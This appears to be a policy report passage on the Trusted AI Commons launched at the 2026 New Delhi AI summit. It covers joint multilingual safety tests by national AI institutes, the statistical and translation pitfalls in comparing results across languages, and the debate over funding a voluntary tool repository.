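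The number of endorsers grew after the summit. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reported on 21 February that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration. The ministry's list now has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. China, Russia, the UK and the US are on it, although the UK and the US had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris. Broad support for the New Delhi declaration was probably easier to get because it imposes no obligations.

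Fewer countries have endorsed the Commons itself. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it by February 2026. They include Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK, but not the US. This count needs checking against an official list. Some figures may be mixed up, since the same commentary gives 22 countries for a different summit document and 20 countries plus UNICEF for another. Nigeria is also missing from the ministry's list of countries that endorsed the declaration, though a country could endorse one document without the other.

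The declaration also mentions a Global AI Impact Commons, which is easy to confuse with the Trusted AI Commons. The Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy them. A hospital could use it to find a chatbot that had worked elsewhere, then use a test from the Trusted AI Commons to check whether the chatbot was safe.

CPPR describes the Trusted AI Commons as a "federated" repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. "Federated" usually means that tools stay on their owners' sites and a shared index links to them. If CPPR uses the word that way, the Commons would be closer to a catalogue like the OECD's than to a store like AIKosh.

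Suppose Tanzania's government wants to check whether an AI system that ranks bids for public contracts is unfair to small firms. Its staff would look for a fairness test in the index, download it from the owner's site, replace the foreign examples with Tanzanian ones and run it under their own rules. They wouldn't need anyone's approval, but nobody would be obliged to help them if the test didn't work.

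India hosts a small secretariat for the Commons, an informal steering group is supposed to meet twice a year, and volunteers contribute the tools. Neither the declaration nor CPPR's account mentions any funding for this work. It is also unclear who may correct or remove a faulty test. If the steering group has to decide, the faulty test could stay in use for six months.

IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons" and a "Guidance Note on AI Governance" among the summit's documents. The guidance note is presumably the one mentioned in the declaration. Searches on 4 December 2026 found no working website for the Commons. Some countries may have private access, but the public does not appear to have a usable platform yet.

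### The 2026 call for open-source tools

The most concrete plan for adding tools to the Commons was an open call for submissions. The OECD launched it in New Delhi on 17 February 2026 with UK AISI, the French AI company Mistral AI, the non-profits Mozilla and ROOST, and the summit's hosts. Developers and researchers anywhere had until 31 March to submit open-source tools for assessing, measuring or monitoring the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI.

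The organisers compared such tools to early open-source antivirus software, which helped people without technical training use computers safely. They argued that many existing tools for checking AI are proprietary or too hard for non-specialists to use. The panel at the launch therefore discussed tools for both technical and non-technical users, and how open source could help regions with little testing capacity.

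The plan had these steps:

1. A developer submits a tool.
2. The organisers select tools from the submissions.
3. The OECD features the selected tools in its catalogue and promotes them with its partners.
4. The submissions inform the "forthcoming" Trusted AI Commons.

The announcement is vaguest about the last step. It doesn't explain whether the Commons would list the tools, store them or only use them to find out what was missing. It also gives no selection criteria. These matter because the catalogue already accepts submissions from anyone without testing them, so a selected tool might have passed a stricter check than the others, or it might only have been better publicised.

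Upload dates don't show which tools came through the call. On 3 June 2026, about two months after the deadline, the OECD added Salesforce's benchmark for AI agents that manage customer relationships, and AI Energy Score, which rates models' energy use. Either could have come through the call or through ordinary submission. A label on each tool selected through the call, with the reasons for choosing it, would show the Commons' secretariat and other users what the call had added.

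### Joint tests by the network of institutes

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has since dropped "safety" from its name, as have the British and American institutes. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

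The network ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| Exercise | Led by | Systems tested | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two models with public weights | Five kinds of harm in ten languages |
| Mid-2025 | Singapore and UK | Agents built on open and closed models | Leaks of sensitive information and fraud (Singapore), cybersecurity (UK) |

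The first joint test was a small pilot. For the second, the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The test used Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Both people and a model graded the replies.

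The second and third exercises had nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The US helped lead the first exercise but isn't named as a participant in the later reports. India wasn't a founding member of the network.

In the multilingual exercise, models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The grader's reliability also varied, so some of the apparent differences between languages could have come from the grading. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, stricter checks of the grader's instructions, and clearer rules for the people who grade answers.

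The size of the exercise limits how finely anyone can read its results. If the 6,000 prompts were divided equally, each language had about 600, or 120 for each kind of harm. Suppose a model gave acceptable replies to 90% of the privacy prompts in two languages. The standard error of the difference between them would be

√(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 120) = 0.039

so a gap would have to be nearly eight percentage points to pass the usual threshold. Comparing individual prompts across languages could detect a smaller gap. But comparing English with nine other languages, on five harms and two models, gives 90 comparisons. Even if language made no difference at all, four or five of them would be expected to pass the threshold by chance.

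The third exercise drew its tasks from public benchmarks, and its main purpose was to learn how to test agents. Participants treated the models' scores as less important than the problems that came up during testing. This was sensible, because an agent's score depends on many choices that a shared benchmark leaves to whoever runs it.

### What the teams have to agree on

Institutes running a joint test need to use exactly the same model as well as the same questions. This is easier when the model's weights are public, but two cloud services may still offer different versions of an open model because one has rounded the weights to save memory. The teams can avoid this by running the same file on their own computers or by agreeing on one service.

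For agents, the number of attempts can matter more than the questions do. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a test server each time it tries. One institute gives it a single attempt and reports a success rate of 30%. Another gives it five and counts the task as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the second institute will report

1 − 0.70⁵ = 0.83

or 83%. Both figures are correct. The first is closer to the risk from an attacker who gets one chance before the victim notices, and the second to the risk from one who can keep trying.

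The teams also need to agree on what counts as an acceptable answer. A model might decline to explain a fraud and then give a useful hint, or warn the user and answer in full. If Japan's markers accept an answer with a hint and Kenya's don't, the results will show a difference between Japanese and Kiswahili that comes from the marking.

Institutes can check for this by having two people mark the same replies before the main test. The simple rate of agreement is misleading when most replies are acceptable. Suppose that of 100 replies, two markers both accept 84 and both reject 4, while each rejects 6 that the other accepts. They agree on 88%, which sounds good. But each accepts 90% of the replies, so they would agree on 82% even if they chose at random at that rate:

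0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes the part due to chance:

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A value of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.33 is poor for a safety test. Of the 16 replies that at least one person rejected, the markers agreed on only four. They could discuss the other 12, write a rule for each kind of disagreement and try again on new replies.

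Marking replies by hand is slow. If both models in the multilingual exercise answered all 6,000 prompts, they produced 12,000 replies, which would take 200 hours to mark at one minute each. Smaller institutes would also have to find markers who know both the language and the subject, which is harder for Kiswahili than for English.

Agreeing on these details takes effort, but once two institutes share a marking guide, either can use the other's results without repeating the whole test. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, written after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, warns that governments, companies and researchers increasingly develop their own methods, which makes it hard to compare results or learn from each other.

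### What a translated test measures

If a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests in English and 160 of the same 200 in Telugu, its safeguards may be weaker in Telugu, but the difference could have other causes.

| Cause | What happened in Telugu | Refusals recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards | All 200 requests were still harmful, and the model refused 160 | 160 |
| Milder translation | 22 requests became harmless and the model answered them. It refused 160 of the other 178 | 160 |
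| Weaker scorer | The model refused 180, but the scorer missed 20 of the refusals | 160 |

In the second row, the model refused 90% of the requests that were still harmful, the same rate as in English. In the third row, it behaved exactly as it did in English. A developer who saw only the totals might spend months improving the model's Telugu safeguards when the problem was in the test.

A translator can easily change how serious a request is. In a language without a common word for stalking, "help me stalk my ex-wife" could become "help me find my ex-wife", which might be an innocent request from a man who owes her money. A translation can also make a request sound worse, and the model might then refuse more often in that language only because of the wording.

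A model grader may be less accurate in Telugu than in English because it was trained on far less Telugu text. It might miss a polite refusal that a Telugu speaker would recognise, or misjudge a reply that mixes the two languages.

A model can also appear safe because it lacks ability. A model with weak Kiswahili might answer a request for malware with a few sentences of nonsense, and a scorer checking only for harmful content would accept the reply. But the model didn't refuse, and a later version with better Kiswahili might write the malware. Testers should therefore count refusals and useless answers separately.

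A tester can find out which of these problems is present:

1. Ask bilingual people to rate how harmful each request is in both languages, without seeing the model's replies. This shows whether the translation changed its severity.
2. Have people mark a sample of replies in both languages, and compare their marks with the grader's.
3. Translate the Telugu replies into English and grade them again. If many marks change, the grader probably has trouble with Telugu, although the second translation could cause errors too.

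Even a perfectly translated safety test can measure the wrong danger. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) warns that measures of toxic language from Western countries may miss hateful speech in developing ones, especially when it is coded. Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, for example, extremist media called Tutsi people cockroaches. A filter built around American insults might take the word literally and miss the slur.

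Laws also differ between countries in the network. Growing a few cannabis plants at home is legal in most of Canada but a serious crime in Singapore. The designers of a joint test on non-violent crime could mark a helpful answer as wrong everywhere, but that would penalise a model for giving Canadians lawful advice. They could let each country decide the right answer, but then the national scores would no longer measure the same thing. If they dropped the question, the test would leave out something Singapore treats as a serious crime.

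Privacy questions raise a similar problem. If an American prompt asks for a stranger's Social Security number, an Indian translator could keep that wording, but few people in India would ask for one. Replacing it with an Aadhaar number, India's national ID, would make the test more realistic, but the model may have had different training on the two kinds of number.

The best solution is probably a two-part test. Every country would use the first part, which would contain requests that are harmful almost everywhere, such as help with poisoning someone. Local experts would write the second part from scratch. South Korea's could cover *jeonse* fraud, and India's could include prompts on caste. Testers would compare countries only on the first part, while a local hospital or regulator might care more about the second.

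A group of organisations in developing countries has started to build tests like these. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes five planned projects, including a multilingual benchmark, a classification of gender-related harms and an evaluation of health information systems. The founders include a centre at IIT Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and Digital Futures Lab, one of the winners of India's second call for proposals. The projects could supply what translated tests lack, although they were still plans at the launch.

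### The dispute over voluntary commons

Supporters of the Trusted AI Commons argue that it gives poorer countries tools they couldn't afford to build. A country can take what it needs without adopting anyone else's laws, and CPPR thinks this could make AI governance possible in places that would otherwise have none. Joining costs almost nothing. Basu (2026), in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, adds that a portal lets India cooperate with developing countries without taking sides between the US, China, Russia and the EU.

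Fewer governments would probably join a platform that imposed duties on them. The US government opposes global governance of AI and, according to CPPR, has not joined even the voluntary Commons. If members had to audit the AI systems used in their countries, for instance, governments without auditors, which the Commons is meant to help, might also stay out.

Critics reply that having many members doesn't ensure that software is maintained. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) point out in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* that the declaration contains no concrete commitments to open-source AI or shared digital resources. They contrast it with recent trade agreements, which bind countries to protect companies' data flows and trade secrets. In their view, a real commons needs more than open files. The people who build and use it should help decide what happens to it, and some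 of its value should go back to those who maintain it.

Without such rules, they expect large AI companies to benefit from unpaid work. A volunteer could spend months writing a Kiswahili safety test, and a trillion-dollar company could use it without paying. This is less clearly unfair than it would be with an ordinary software library, because Kiswahili speakers also benefit when the company finds a fault in its model. But the volunteer still has to earn a living, and the test will go out of date if she stops working on it.

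The organisers' comparison with antivirus software supports the critics here. An antivirus program is useful only if someone keeps adding new viruses to its list. Cisco has backed ClamAV, a well-known open-source antivirus program, since 2013. Safety tests need similar upkeep because attackers find new jailbreaks and old questions leak into training data.

India's earlier portals give some idea of what to expect. During its G20 presidency in 2023, India launched a global repository of digital public infrastructure, such as payment and identity systems, and its electronics and IT ministry maintains it. India has also proposed a cybersecurity portal at the United Nations. Basu calls the results so far "relatively modest", though he notes that the work is unfinished. He also worries that governments will submit only their successes. A portal for safety tools could have the same weakness if countries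 list their own tests without others' criticisms of them.

Funding seems to be a more urgent problem than the lack of binding duties. The network of institutes is also voluntary, but it completed three joint exercises in its first year. Its members had paid staff who could write prompts, run models and debate how to score the results. The Commons has a secretariat and volunteers but no announced budget. The OECD's *Safer together* recommends that even the institutes' network should have a central secretariat to standardise tests, coordinate research and secure funding.

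Starting would take little money. Maintaining Inspect Evals cost roughly £212,000 a year at the rate its maintainers were working in autumn 2025. If the 22 countries that reportedly support the Commons split that amount equally, each would pay less than £10,000 a year. A team covering many languages would cost more. The poorest members could pay less or nothing. Chandrasekhar and Ávila point to Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays people to maintain open-source software, as a model that other governments could expand.

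A maintenance fund could not make a government act on a bad test result, so it would not resolve Amnesty International's complaint, which CPPR cites, that AI summits produce "soft governance instruments" instead of real progress. Public money could also give the largest donors control over which tests get written. To limit this, the fund could reserve some board seats for users in countries that pay little, and publish its reasons for each grant.

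So far, the Commons has wide political backing, a framework and a completed call for tools, but its supporters can't yet point to a ministry that has used it to test anything. The critics are right about the missing commitments, but the Commons is less than a year old, so the lack of public results is weak evidence that a voluntary platform can't work. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, will be a good time to ask how many tools people can download from the Commons, which countries have used them, and how long a reported fault takes to fix.
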